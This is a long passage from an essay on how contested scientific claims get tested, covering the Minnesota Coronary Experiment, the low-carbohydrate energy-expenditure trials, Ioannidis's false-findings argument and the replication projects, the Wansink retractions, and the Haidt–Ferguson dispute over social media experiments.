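Leng's counts also suggest that critics became bolder as the advice spread. Only 4 of the 28 reviews from the first seven years were unfavorable, compared with 13 of the 34 from the next eight. Doubters kept publishing in medical journals after the advice was endorsed, but a reader of a favorable review was unlikely to learn from it that three of the four trials had failed.

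Mann became the best-known of these doubters. His study of Masai herders in East Africa, who ate a great deal of saturated fat but had low cholesterol, was a proper attempt to refute the hypothesis. Keys suggested that the Masai were often half-starved, or that their bodies had learned to make less cholesterol. Either might be true, but a hypothesis becomes hard to test when exceptions can be explained in this way. In 1977 Mann declared the hypothesis dead in the New England Journal of Medicine. The journal took the unusual step of printing a full-length rebuttal by a Heart Association committee, which conceded that the proof was suggestive but not unequivocal. Mann later called the hypothesis the greatest health scam of the century, which added nothing to the case against it.

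### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

The largest test of the diet ran from 1968 to 1973 in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home in Minnesota. Ivan Frantz led it with federal funding, and Keys was co-leader. So believers in the hypothesis set up an experiment that could have shown it to be wrong.

*Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues, 2016) reports that Frantz's team randomly assigned 9,570 patients to one of two diets that looked alike. One was similar to the usual hospital food, with about 18.5 percent of calories from saturated fat. The other used corn oil and corn-oil margarine to cut this to 9.2 percent. Cholesterol fell by 13.8 percent on the corn-oil diet and by 1.0 percent on the ordinary one, as Keys would have predicted. But the patients on corn oil didn't live any longer.

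Some of these results were public before 2016, although they are often said to have stayed hidden until then. The trial was presented at a conference in 1975, a master's student analyzed the deaths in 1981, and Frantz published the main results in 1989. Ramsden's team recovered more from old magnetic tapes and paper files, including cholesterol readings for 2,355 patients who had been on the diets for at least a year, and 149 of the 295 autopsy files.

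One new finding was that the risk of death was 22 percent higher for each drop of 30 milligrams per deciliter in a patient's cholesterol. Corn oil is an unlikely explanation, because the association was about as strong among patients who ate the ordinary diet and was absent in patients under 65. It seems more plausible that illness was lowering the cholesterol of frail old people who were going to die anyway. Autopsies found signs of a heart attack in 31 of 76 patients on corn oil and 16 of 73 on the ordinary diet. That difference is worrying, but about half the autopsy files are still missing.

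Walter Willett, then head of nutrition at Harvard's school of public health, used the *Research Review* of Harvard's Nutrition Source to dismiss the paper as a historical footnote. His strongest objection was that the trial lost nearly three-quarters of its patients in the first year because the hospitals were discharging them. Arteries take decades to clog, so a few months of corn oil may not make much difference. He also objected that the diet lacked omega-3 fats, which are now thought to be important. The omega-3 objection may be right, but it amends the hypothesis after a test that its leading proponent had helped design.

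Ramsden and colleagues also combined the Minnesota trial with four other trials of similar oils. Their best estimate was 13 percent more coronary deaths on the oils, but the plausible range was from 17 percent fewer to 54 percent more. The trials therefore did not show that the diet saved lives, but they did not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

Sixteen years passed between the end of the Minnesota trial and Frantz's paper. In that time, a Senate committee told Americans to eat less saturated fat, and a 1984 National Institutes of Health (NIH) conference recommended the same for everyone over two. Ramsden and colleagues speculate that the investigators wanted to know whether the theory or the trial had failed, and that journals might have rejected a result that so contradicted accepted opinion. Frantz later told the journalist Gary Taubes that the team had been disappointed by how the trial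 came out.

Researchers have more reason to be disappointed by results that contradict a popular, officially endorsed hypothesis, so endorsement probably contributed to the delay. But researchers in obscure fields leave unwelcome results unpublished too. Popularity probably also helped the trial happen, since nobody would have fed corn oil to thousands of patients to test a little-known idea.

### Taubes raises money for a test

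Taubes brought the rival hypothesis to a mass audience in July 2002 with a New York Times Magazine article called "What if It's All Been a Big Fat Lie?" He argued that carbohydrate rather than fat might be making Americans fat, and developed the case in *Good Calories, Bad Calories* (2007) and *Why We Get Fat* (2010).

In the version that scientists tested, carbohydrate raises insulin, and insulin traps fat in fat cells. The rest of the body then runs short of fuel, so the person gets hungrier and burns less energy. If this is right, people who replace carbohydrate with fat should burn more energy even when they eat the same number of calories. Some advocates of low-carbohydrate diets promised an extra 400 to 600 calories a day, according to Hall, Guo and Speakman (2019), in *Do low-carbohydrate diets increase energy expenditure?*

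In 2012 Taubes and the physician Peter Attia founded the Nutrition Science Initiative to pay for decisive trials. Most of its money came from the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold. The initiative helped fund three trials, and for one of them it recruited scientists who doubted the hypothesis, including Kevin Hall of the NIH. That trial came close to an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree on the test in advance.

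### Seventeen men in a ward

Seventeen overweight or obese men lived for eight weeks in hospital wards where researchers controlled all their food. For the first four weeks they ate a diet high in carbohydrate and sugar. For the next four they ate a ketogenic diet with the same calories and protein, but so little carbohydrate that the body runs mainly on fat. They spent two days a week in sealed chambers that measured how much energy they burned. The researchers decided in advance to compare the last two chamber days on each diet, and that a difference of at least 150 calories a day would matter.

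That comparison showed a difference of 33 calories, which could easily be due to chance. Hall reported in *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (2016) that, over all the chamber days, the men burned 57 more calories a day on the ketogenic diet. That small increase faded with time. The men also lost body fat more slowly after the switch, although their insulin had fallen sharply.

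The trial had weaknesses. Every man ate the diets in the same order, so any change over time could look like an effect of diet. A second method, doubly labeled water, gave an increase of 151 calories a day. For this method, people drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the rate at which these leave the body shows how much carbon dioxide the person produces.

To convert carbon dioxide into calories, researchers need the ratio of carbon dioxide produced to oxygen used, which is lower when the body burns fat. An amount of carbon dioxide that represents 3,000 calories at a ratio of 0.85 represents about 3,150 at 0.80, so an error of 0.05 in the ratio can produce a difference as large as the one the trial was meant to detect.

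In *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (2019), Mark Friedman of the Nutrition Science Initiative and his colleague Appel reanalyzed the public data for the days outside the chambers. By Hall's account, they reported an increase of about 200 to 300 calories. Hall objected in *Mystery or method?* (2019) that they had applied ratios from the chamber days, when the men were eating slightly more than they burned, to days when the men were drawing on their body fat. After correcting this, he got an increase of 185 calories, which was no longer statistically significant. The increase fell to 59 calories when he left out two men whose figures made no physical sense. One had apparently burned 1,741 calories a day more than he ate while gaining a little weight or fat.

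### DIETFITS and the search for responders

Taubes's hypothesis might still be right for people who produce a lot of insulin. The DIETFITS trial at Stanford tested this by assigning 609 overweight adults to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet for a year. *Examining differences between overweight women and men in 12-month weight loss study*, a later analysis, explains that participants first cut fat or carbohydrate to 20 grams a day and then raised it.

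The review *Beyond Calories* describes results published in 2018, in which the low-carbohydrate group lost 6.0 kilograms on average and the low-fat group lost 5.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither the participants' insulin response nor their genes predicted which diet would suit them.

Proponents could fairly answer that both groups had cut down on sugar and refined grains, so the low-fat diet wasn't the kind they blamed for obesity. *Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss* summarizes later analyses in which people who cut more sugar and fast-digesting carbohydrate also lost more weight, while the change in fat intake didn't predict weight loss. But participants weren't randomly assigned to follow their diets more or less strictly, so those who cut more sugar may also have been more careful about everything else.

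### A result in the hypothesis's favor

Cara Ebbeling and David Ludwig of Boston Children's Hospital, the hypothesis's leading scientific advocates, ran the third trial. In an earlier study of 21 people, they had found that participants used about 300 more calories a day on a very-low-carbohydrate diet, but that diet also contained more protein, which itself raises energy use. In the new trial, 164 adults first lost about 12 percent of their weight. The researchers then supplied their food for 20 weeks, assigning them to diets with 20, 40 or 60 percent carbohydrate. All three diets had the same share of protein.

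Ludwig, Lakin and colleagues (2019) report in *Scientific discourse in the era of open science* that people on the low-carbohydrate diet burned 200 to 280 more calories a day than those on the high-carbohydrate diet. That is about half of what some advocates had promised, but it would be more than enough to affect a person's weight.

Ebbeling and Ludwig posted their full data, and Hall and his colleague Juen Guo reanalyzed it within weeks. They noted that the original plan was to measure changes from before the weight loss, but the published analysis measured them from after it. With the original baseline, the effect was no longer significant. Ludwig's team answered that they had changed the plan before learning who had eaten which diet, and that the later baseline was more appropriate because it came just before the diets diverged.

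Hall and Guo also found that many participants' figures didn't add up. They calculated

unexplained energy = food eaten − energy burned − change in body stores

and the effect of diet shrank when they removed people with large discrepancies. These participants lived mostly at home, so some had probably eaten food that nobody recorded. However, energy burned is part of the formula. Suppose a diet really does raise someone's energy use by 500 calories, and the person makes up for it with unrecorded snacks. Hall and Guo's rule would remove that person, and the real effect along with them. Their reanalysis gives good reason to distrust the measurements, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

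By the end of DIETFITS, the groups reported getting about 30 and 48 percent of their calories from carbohydrate, less than half the contrast in Ludwig's trial, also from 2018. If the effect on calories burned is proportional to that contrast, the low-carbohydrate group should have burned about 100 more calories a day than the other group. Over a year, it should then have lost perhaps 2 or 3 more kilograms, allowing for lighter bodies burning less. The observed difference was 0.7 kilograms, and the upper end of its plausible range was 1.6. Participants could have eaten more to compensate, but the hypothesis predicts that they would be less hungry.

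### Insiders, outsiders and official advice

Advocates of the carbohydrate hypothesis had to convince scientists before they could change official advice, so they had a strong reason to pay for tests. Advocates of the fat hypothesis had won official support before the main trial results were published, and a failed trial could only hurt their position. This difference shows in how quickly unfavorable results came out. Hall registered his protocol in 2014 and published unfavorable results in 2016, whereas the Minnesota results took 16 years to appear.

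Changes in research practice over forty years explain some of this. In 1973 hardly anyone registered trials in advance or posted data for opponents to examine. Paying for tests didn't make the advocates much more willing to accept failure. Taubes still defends the hypothesis, and in 2021 Ludwig and his allies published a revised version that puts more emphasis on fast-digesting carbohydrate and slow changes in the body.

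That year Hall's group also tested the prediction about hunger. Twenty people in a ward spent two weeks on each of two diets, eating as much as they liked. They ate nearly 700 calories a day less on the low-fat, high-carbohydrate diet than on the ketogenic one, although their insulin was higher. Proponents reply that two weeks is too short for the body to adapt to burning fat.

The evidence for cutting saturated fat is stronger than the Minnesota trial suggests, but weaker than decades of confident advice implied. In 2020 Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed randomized trials and found that eating less saturated fat for at least two years reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by about 17 percent, with little or no effect on deaths.

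The American dietary guidelines published in January 2026 keep the old limit of 10 percent of calories from saturated fat, but recommend full-fat dairy and allow butter and beef tallow for cooking. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who issued them, is a prominent critic of the old advice, and Science 2.0's *How Ancel Keys Went From MAHA Hero To MAHA Villain* (MAHA is Kennedy's slogan, "Make America Healthy Again") accuses him of getting Keys's work wrong. The guidelines also say that people with certain chronic diseases may benefit from eating less carbohydrate. Official advice has therefore moved somewhat toward Taubes's side, even though two of the three trials its supporters helped pay for went against it.

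## The claim that most published research findings are false

The researchers who ran the Minnesota diet trial took 16 years to publish a result that disappointed them. If enough researchers leave unwelcome results unpublished, or search their data until something looks significant, journals will fill up with false findings. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that this had already happened in most fields.

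This claim is a risk hypothesis about science, since doctors and patients act on what journals publish. Nobody had measured how many published findings were false when Ioannidis made it. He didn't campaign for the claim, but he gave the paper a title newspapers could use and published it in PLoS Medicine, which is free to read. The Atlantic profiled him in 2010. By April 2014 the paper had more than a million views, the first from its publisher to reach that number, according to Language Log's *PLOS interview with John Ioannidis*.

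### The chance that a positive finding is true

Ioannidis calculates this chance from four quantities:

- **Prior odds (R).** The number of true relationships that researchers in a field test, divided by the number of false ones.
- **Power.** The chance that a study detects a relationship that exists.
- **False-positive rate (α).** The chance that a study finds a relationship that doesn't exist, usually 5 percent.
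- **Bias (u).** The share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for example because they redefined the disease or left out some patients.

The formula is

chance of being true = T / (T + F)

where T = R × [power + u × (1 − power)] and F = α + u × (1 − α). T stands for the true positives and F for the false ones.

Suppose researchers test 1,100 possible causes of a disease, of which 100 are real, so R is 0.1. With 80 percent power, they detect 80 of the real causes. They also get false positives for 5 percent of the other 1,000, or 50. Of their 130 positive findings, 62 percent are true. If bias then turns 30 percent of the negative results into positive ones, it adds 6 real causes and 285 false ones, and only 86 of the 421 positive findings, or 20 percent, are true.

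Ioannidis gives the same one-in-five figure for large exploratory studies of disease risks. He gives 85 percent for a good randomized trial of a treatment with an even chance of working. His conclusion that most findings are false therefore depends on most research being exploratory, small, or badly biased.

### Whether the assumptions contain the conclusion

Within three months, PLoS Medicine had published two critical letters about this dependence. In *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, Pauker (2005) pointed out that the conclusion rested on presumed low prior odds. In *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, Wren (2005) objected that nobody can know what those odds are.

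The most damaging criticism came from the statisticians Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland (2007), in a reply subtitled *Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that there were more false claims than many people suspected, but they found "a degree of circularity" in the proof. Findings came out more likely true than false only for the kinds of study to which Ioannidis had assigned prior odds of at least even. Goodman and Greenland attributed this to his bias term and to his treating all significant results alike, regardless of their strength.

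Pauker's version of the formula helps show what they meant. The odds after a study are the odds before it multiplied by a factor that measures the strength of the evidence. Without bias, this factor is power divided by α, or 16 in the example. Bias of 30 percent reduces it to about 2.6. Suppose the researchers keep the same power but use a stricter threshold, so that only one false relationship in a thousand passes by chance. Without bias, the factor would rise to 800, which is overwhelming evidence. With bias, it rises only to 2.9 in this model, and the chance that a finding is true rises only from 20 to 22 percent.

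Ioannidis (2007) answered that his equations worked for any threshold, that he had also presented versions without bias, and that many studies had documented strong bias. But his model assumes that bias turns the same share of negative results positive at every threshold. That seems wrong, because dropping a few patients who weaken a result can move it just past the usual threshold but will rarely make it look overwhelming. Goodman and Greenland were right that Ioannidis had not proved the claim in his title, but their objection did not settle how much bias there was. Somebody would have to measure that.

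Goodman and Greenland also disputed his claim that findings in "hot" fields are less likely to be true. This matters here because publicizing a risk hypothesis can make its field hot. Suppose ten teams test each of the 1,100 possible causes, without bias. At least one team will almost certainly find a link for each real cause, but also for about 40 percent of the false ones. A reader who hears only that some team has found a link should give it about a 20 percent chance of being true. Goodman and Greenland replied that each individual study is as reliable as before, which is also correct. Extra teams help if they publish all their results, but do harm if they publish only the positive ones. In the same unbiased example, a second independent positive result raises the chance that a link is true from 62 to 96 percent. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this case for replication in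 *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

Despite all this attention, a small error in the paper went uncorrected for 17 years, until the journal published a *Correction* (Ioannidis, 2022). The table for the biased case was missing a set of parentheses, though the formula in the text was correct.

### An estimate from published p-values

In January 2013 the statisticians Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek posted a rival estimate, *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013). Their program collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of four leading medical journals and one epidemiology journal. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

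When there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so false positives should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Real effects mostly produce values near 0. If 1,000 significant results include only 50 with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, then each of the five bands of width 0.01 below 0.05 contains at most about 50 false positives, so at most about 250 of the 1,000 results are false. Jager and Leek used a more refined version of this reasoning and estimated that 14 percent of the results they examined were false.

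Leek hadn't sought publicity. In *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper* (2013), he says he mentioned the paper only to local friends, but MIT's Technology Review covered it within days. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, promptly criticized it on his blog. Researchers who try many analyses and report the best one (p-hacking) produce false positives whose p-values aren't evenly spread. Jager and Leek responded with a simulation in which everyone ran 20 tests and reported only the smallest p-value. Their method still worked fairly well when the true rate was around 14 percent. That is reassuring only if a much higher true rate would have produced a different estimate.

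They submitted the paper to the journal Biostatistics after this burst of interest, and the journal invited other statisticians to reply. Gelman and Keith O'Rourke called the attempt "hopeless," according to Science News' *There's something suspicious about using statistics to test statistics*. Ioannidis objected to the automatic collection of p-values, the method and the data. But several critics also collected new data, which Leek welcomed in *Is most science false?* (2013). The publicity may have encouraged the journal to invite the replies, although Leek doesn't say so.

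Two other researchers, Ulrich Schimmack and František Bartoš, later followed the critics' suggestions in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023). They examined only clinical trials, improved the collection of results and used one result from each abstract. They also changed the method, estimating the largest number of findings that could be false rather than the number that were.

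Schimmack and Bartoš estimated that 30 of every 100 tests produce a significant result before journals select for significance. The number of false positives would be highest if the studies detected every real effect. In that case, about 74 of the 100 tests were of effects that don't exist, and about 4 of those came out positive by chance. The maximum share of false positives is therefore 4 of the 30 significant results, or roughly 13 percent, with a plausible range of 8 to 21 percent. Schimmack and Bartoš also found strong evidence that journals favor significant results, as Ioannidis had suspected.

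Neither estimate contradicts what Ioannidis wrote about good trials, since he expected 15 percent of their findings to be false. Jager and Leek's estimate that only 11 percent of findings in the American Journal of Epidemiology were false is harder to reconcile with his argument, because the journal publishes many observational studies. However, their method counts a correlation as true if it isn't a fluke. People who carry matches really do get more lung cancer, and a p-value can't show that the matches are harmless. The 11 percent figure is therefore too optimistic for a risk hypothesis.

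### Repeating a hundred psychology studies

A more direct test is to repeat the studies. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers coordinated by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals and published the results in 2015 as *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. They asked the original authors for materials and for comments on their replication plans, and registered each plan publicly before collecting data.

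The paper cites Ioannidis's argument as one reason for the project. It also cites two drug companies that had reproduced only 11 and 25 percent of landmark findings in cell biology but had released no details that anyone could check. Psychologists had other reasons too. In 2011, when the project began, a leading journal published evidence for extrasensory perception, and the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted inventing data.

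Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported significant results. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have been significant too, but only 35 were. The average effect was half its original size.

In March 2016 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues argued in Science that the data were consistent with high reproducibility. They pointed out that some replications differed greatly from the originals. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Replications whose plans the original authors endorsed succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the rest. Gilbert's team also noted that an earlier project repeated each of its studies in about 36 laboratories and confirmed 85 percent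 of them from the pooled data. They calculated that it would have confirmed 34 percent with only one laboratory per study.

Members of the collaboration replied in the same issue that the earlier project hadn't chosen its studies at random, so its success rate was weak evidence about psychology in general. Authors might also have withheld endorsement because they already doubted their own results would hold up. The collaboration members concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but didn't yet justify either.

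Collins warned that arguments about failed replications go on indefinitely, but Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested Gilbert's explanation that poor plans had caused the failures. They took ten of the replications whose plans had worried the original authors, revised the plans with expert reviewers, and ran both the old and the new versions in several laboratories. If Gilbert was right, the effects should have been larger with the revised plans. In 2020 they reported a typical correlation of 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Gilbert's criticism was rigorous and led to a good test, but it was mostly wrong about these ten studies.

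### Repeating 274 claims

The largest project of this kind was published in Nature in April 2026 as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). It tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields that included economics, education and political science. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the program behind the project.

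The new studies supported 55 percent of the claims. When each paper counted equally, the figure was 49 percent. Papers also did better or worse depending on the definition of success, and Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions, four of which the 2015 project had also used:

| Measure of success | 100 psychology studies (2015) | 164 papers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| New result is statistically significant | 36% | 49% |
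| Original effect lies within the new study's margin of error | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers judge that it replicated | 39% | 51% |
| Old and new data combined are significant | 68% | 75% |

The combined measure is too generous because it includes the original results, which journals had selected for being positive. The margin-of-error measure can be too harsh because it counts an effect as a failure if the new study finds it real but smaller. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so many of the surviving effects were probably much weaker than reported.

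These results don't settle whether most of the findings were false. If the new studies had a 99 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a success rate of 49 percent implies that about 48 percent of the original findings were true. If they had only an 80 percent chance, because real effects are smaller than reported, about 60 percent were true. Tyner and colleagues add that a finding can replicate and still be misinterpreted, because both studies may share the same flaw. They consider overconfidence a bigger problem than failed replications. Ioannidis's title was probably too strong for the social sciences, but his warning was much more accurate than most researchers would have liked.

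### The quarrel over tone

As the debate grew more public, a lot of criticism moved from journals to blogs and social media, where it was faster and often ruder. In *Statistics and the crisis of scientific replication* (2014), Gelman wrote that top psychology journals routinely published "ridiculous" claims. His examples included a paper claiming that people react differently to hurricanes with male and female names.

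The psychologist Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, had edited the hurricane paper for PNAS. In September 2016, a draft column she wrote for the association's magazine circulated online. In it she accused some critics of "methodological terrorism" and complained that self-appointed data police were attacking people's careers with no editor to check them. The published version dropped the phrase but kept the complaint. Gelman and others answered that journals were slow and reluctant to print criticism, and that researchers seldom admitted mistakes that others pointed out.

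Both sides had a case. Gelman's blog criticized Jager and Leek's paper within days, while the journal's replies took months. But the psychologist Amy Cuddy received much personal abuse along with legitimate criticism of "power posing". In 2010 she and two colleagues studied 42 people and reported that holding an expansive posture changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Her 2012 TED talk made the idea famous. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested it on 200 people, who said they felt more powerful but showed no such changes in hormones or behavior. Cuddy's co-author Dana Carney publicly abandoned the claim the following year. Ranehill's experiment would have been just as informative without the online abuse.

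Rudeness is also a poor guide to the quality of a critic's work. The Replicability-Index post *Ioannidis is Wrong Most of the Time* (2020) is combative, but the same blog later posted a draft of Schimmack and Bartoš's careful analysis.

Publicity also brought the warning to people with other aims. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop points out on BishopBlog that a government could use demands for open data to dismiss asbestos or pesticide rules that rest on older studies. In May 2025 President Trump cited a "reproducibility crisis" in an executive order on the science federal agencies may use. An official who wants to ignore a particular risk can now cite the replication debate without finding fault in the evidence for that risk.

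### Brian Wansink's blog post

Brian Wansink, who ran a food laboratory at Cornell University, was one of the best-known scientists to lose his reputation in this period. In *Mindless Eating* (2006) he argued that large plates and packages, along with other cues, make people overeat without noticing. Newspapers and television often covered his studies, and from 2007 to 2009 he directed the government center responsible for the American dietary guidelines.

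In November 2016 Wansink published a blog post praising a visiting student who "never said no". He had given her data from a failed study of diners at an Italian buffet and told her something in it must be salvageable. She kept trying new analyses until she had enough results for several papers. Wansink meant the post as career advice, but many readers recognized it as a description of p-hacking.

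Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown, none of whom worked at Cornell, then checked four papers based on the buffet data. Many of their checks didn't require the data. If 20 people rate a pizza in whole numbers, for example, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. In January 2017 they reported about 150 inconsistencies in the four papers. They and others later found problems in much of Wansink's other work. One study of how to get children to choose apples had used preschoolers, not children aged 8 to 11 as reported.

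Judging by the dates, the blog post seems to have triggered the scrutiny. Wansink had been famous for a decade without attracting a comparable audit, and within two months of the post, critics had begun one, starting with the data he had described. Newspapers had been reporting his findings without checking them, which fits the earlier evidence that media attention doesn't indicate that a result will replicate. But his fame probably made the scrutiny much more thorough. An obscure researcher who published the same confession might have received only a few angry comments, whereas Wansink had hundreds of papers to examine and a reputation that interested journalists. In 2018 BuzzFeed News obtained emails in which he urged colleagues to search data for publishable results.

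That September the JAMA family of medical journals retracted six of Wansink's papers at once. The same week, Cornell announced that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and would resign. He denied any fraud or intentional misreporting.

### Why there were so many tests

Most of these tests took few resources. Jager and Leek needed a computer program and public abstracts, and Wansink's critics needed little more than arithmetic. The Open Science Collaboration chose areas of psychology where many studies cost little to repeat, and volunteers did much of the work.

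The people involved also agreed on what would count as evidence. Goodman and Greenland used the same kind of probability calculation as Ioannidis and published in the same journal. Gilbert's team reanalyzed data that the collaboration itself had posted. Researchers could find out who was right without waiting for a nuclear war or forty years of warming. Many reputations were at risk, but no industry stood to lose billions of dollars if psychology experiments proved unreliable.

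Publicity probably helped recruit volunteers and donors. Laura and John Arnold, who had paid for most of Taubes's nutrition initiative, also funded the psychology project. But a related project on cancer biology suggests that cost mattered more. It had much of the same leadership and benefited from the same public concern, but when it ended in 2021, the researchers had completed only 50 of the 193 experiments they had planned to repeat from 53 prominent papers. Laboratory work was expensive, and the papers never contained enough detail to repeat an experiment without asking the original authors, some of whom didn't help.

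## Social media and teenage mental health

Part of the claim that social media harms teenagers can be tested for about the cost of an ordinary psychology experiment. A researcher asks some students to stay off Instagram for three weeks, leaves others alone, and compares how they feel. Unlike the replication debate, this dispute threatens some of the world's richest companies, and parents have to make decisions before it is settled.

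Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, took the claim to a mass audience in March 2024 with *The Anxious Generation*. He argues that children lost unsupervised play and gained smartphones, and that the combination made them anxious and depressed. Critics have concentrated almost entirely on social media. Haidt thinks heavy use does harm in several ways, including lost sleep, less time with friends, constant comparison with others, and addiction. He expects girls to suffer more than boys.

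### Two claims in one book

Haidt makes two claims that need different evidence. He argues that heavy social media use makes individual teenagers anxious or depressed, which researchers can test by experiment. He also argues that the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness in many Western countries. Because this second claim is about past events, researchers have to test it by comparing places and dates.

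Either claim could be true without the other. If social media badly harmed only a few teenagers, national mental health figures might hardly change. If it harmed everybody by ending the habit of meeting in person, someone who quit alone might feel no better, and an experiment on individuals would find no effect.

People often confuse changes across the whole population with harms to individuals. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told a Senate committee that research had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health in young people, and he cited a National Academies report. Haidt and Rausch (2026) point out in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the finding he cited concerned population-wide changes, and that the same report had a long chapter on harms to individuals.

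### Criticism before the book

Since 2019, Haidt has collected studies on all sides of the question in a public Google document, with the psychologist Jean Twenge and his chief researcher, Zach Rausch. Rausch and Haidt describe the document in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), a series on Haidt's newsletter, After Babel. So they had been inviting criticism for five years when the book came out.

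Skeptics had also studied the question. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

A share of 0.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, looking only at social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression. The association was about 0.20 for girls, or roughly 4 percent of the variation, and 0.04 for boys. The narrower measure was a better test of Haidt's thesis, since the original one included whether children shared their toys. But neither analysis can show whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls use more social media.

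### Ferguson's 27 experiments

Experiments can answer that question. In early 2024 Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published a meta-analysis of 27 of them. Journals are slow, so he had almost certainly written it before the book came out, and he aimed it at claims that Haidt and Twenge had published in 2020. (To find experiments, he used a blog post whose author had taken them from Haidt's Google document.)

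Most of the experiments asked people to use less social media for a while. They measured the results with different questionnaires, so Ferguson converted each result to Cohen's d, a measure of effect size:

d = difference between the two groups' average scores / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. One common wellbeing questionnaire has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a d of 0.1 is a difference of 0.7 points. In this dispute, a positive d means people did better with less social media.

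Ferguson's average was 0.088, or about 0.6 points, with a plausible range from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the effect was no different from zero, and that this undermined Haidt's and Twenge's causal claims. In April, according to After Babel, he tweeted that reducing social media time had "NO impact on mental health." The range doesn't justify that claim, because it includes 0.19 as well as zero. He could fairly have said that the average effect was probably below 0.21, the threshold he had set in advance for an effect worth taking seriously.

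### A statistician from outside the field

On August 29, 2024, Rausch and Haidt replied that Ferguson had combined experiments that should be analyzed separately. They argued that heavy users go through withdrawal when they stop, so a one-day experiment should make people feel worse, and only a longer one can reveal a benefit. They therefore did a subgroup analysis, averaging the studies separately by type and length. The ten experiments that lasted at least two weeks had an average effect of 0.20, while the four that lasted less than a week averaged −0.17.

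Subgroups can reveal a real difference that an overall average hides, but an analyst who has already seen the results can choose subgroups that give the desired answer. Haidt had a partial defense, because his book had already said that withdrawal usually lasts a few weeks, though it hadn't named two weeks as the cutoff.

Matthew Jané, a graduate student who specialized in meta-analysis, posted *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024) the same day. He began by saying that he knew nothing about the research on social media and mental health. He objected that Rausch and Haidt had used simple averages and had given no ranges of uncertainty. A meta-analysis normally gives more weight to more precise studies:

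weight = 1 / (variance of the true effects + variance from the study's limited sample)

The largest of the 27 experiments had 1,661 participants, and one of the smaller ones had 86. If all the experiments measured the same effect, the larger would get about 20 times as much weight as the smaller. But the effects seemed to differ a lot, and even a very large experiment measures only one of them. With the variation that Jané estimated, the larger experiment gets less than twice as much weight.

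So weighting lowered the average for the longer experiments only from 0.20 to 0.18. The uncertainty mattered more, because Jané's range ran from −0.005 to 0.360. That range just includes zero but also effects well above Ferguson's threshold, so his calculation supported neither side's headline.

Jané also thought it was better to use each experiment's actual length than to split the experiments into two groups at two weeks. When he fitted a straight line, he found almost no relationship between length and benefit. Rausch and Haidt answered that a single ten-week experiment had flattened the line. Its students had cut down on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat as instructed, but had switched to other apps, and their total screen time hadn't fallen.

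In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response* (2024), Jané agreed with readers who said he should have allowed for a curve. He fitted one with and without the disputed experiment, but the results were too uncertain to strongly support either side. The average fell to 0.098 when he counted only experiments longer than two weeks, instead of including those that lasted exactly two weeks.

That last figure is too low. Jané's code records two experiments by Melissa Hunt's team as one week long. After Babel lists them as three and four weeks long, and Jané had earlier put them among the longer experiments. Their effects were 0.23 and 0.37, so including them would raise the average. The answer may depend less on the dividing line than he suggested.

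Rausch and Haidt revised their post on September 10. They added weighted averages and ranges, dropped the series title "The Case for Causality," thanked Jané, and kept a public copy of the original. Their new average for the longer experiments was 0.16, with a range from 0.06 to 0.26. Jané's range was wider, mainly because he used a more cautious method. Although Rausch and Haidt kept their conclusion, they accepted a stranger's technical criticism within 12 days.

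### The errors in Ferguson's data

In April, David Stein, an independent scholar, had criticized Ferguson in *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*. Stein had also criticized Haidt's work, and Haidt hired him as a research assistant that summer. Rausch and Haidt used Stein's analysis in a published list of errors in Ferguson's data.

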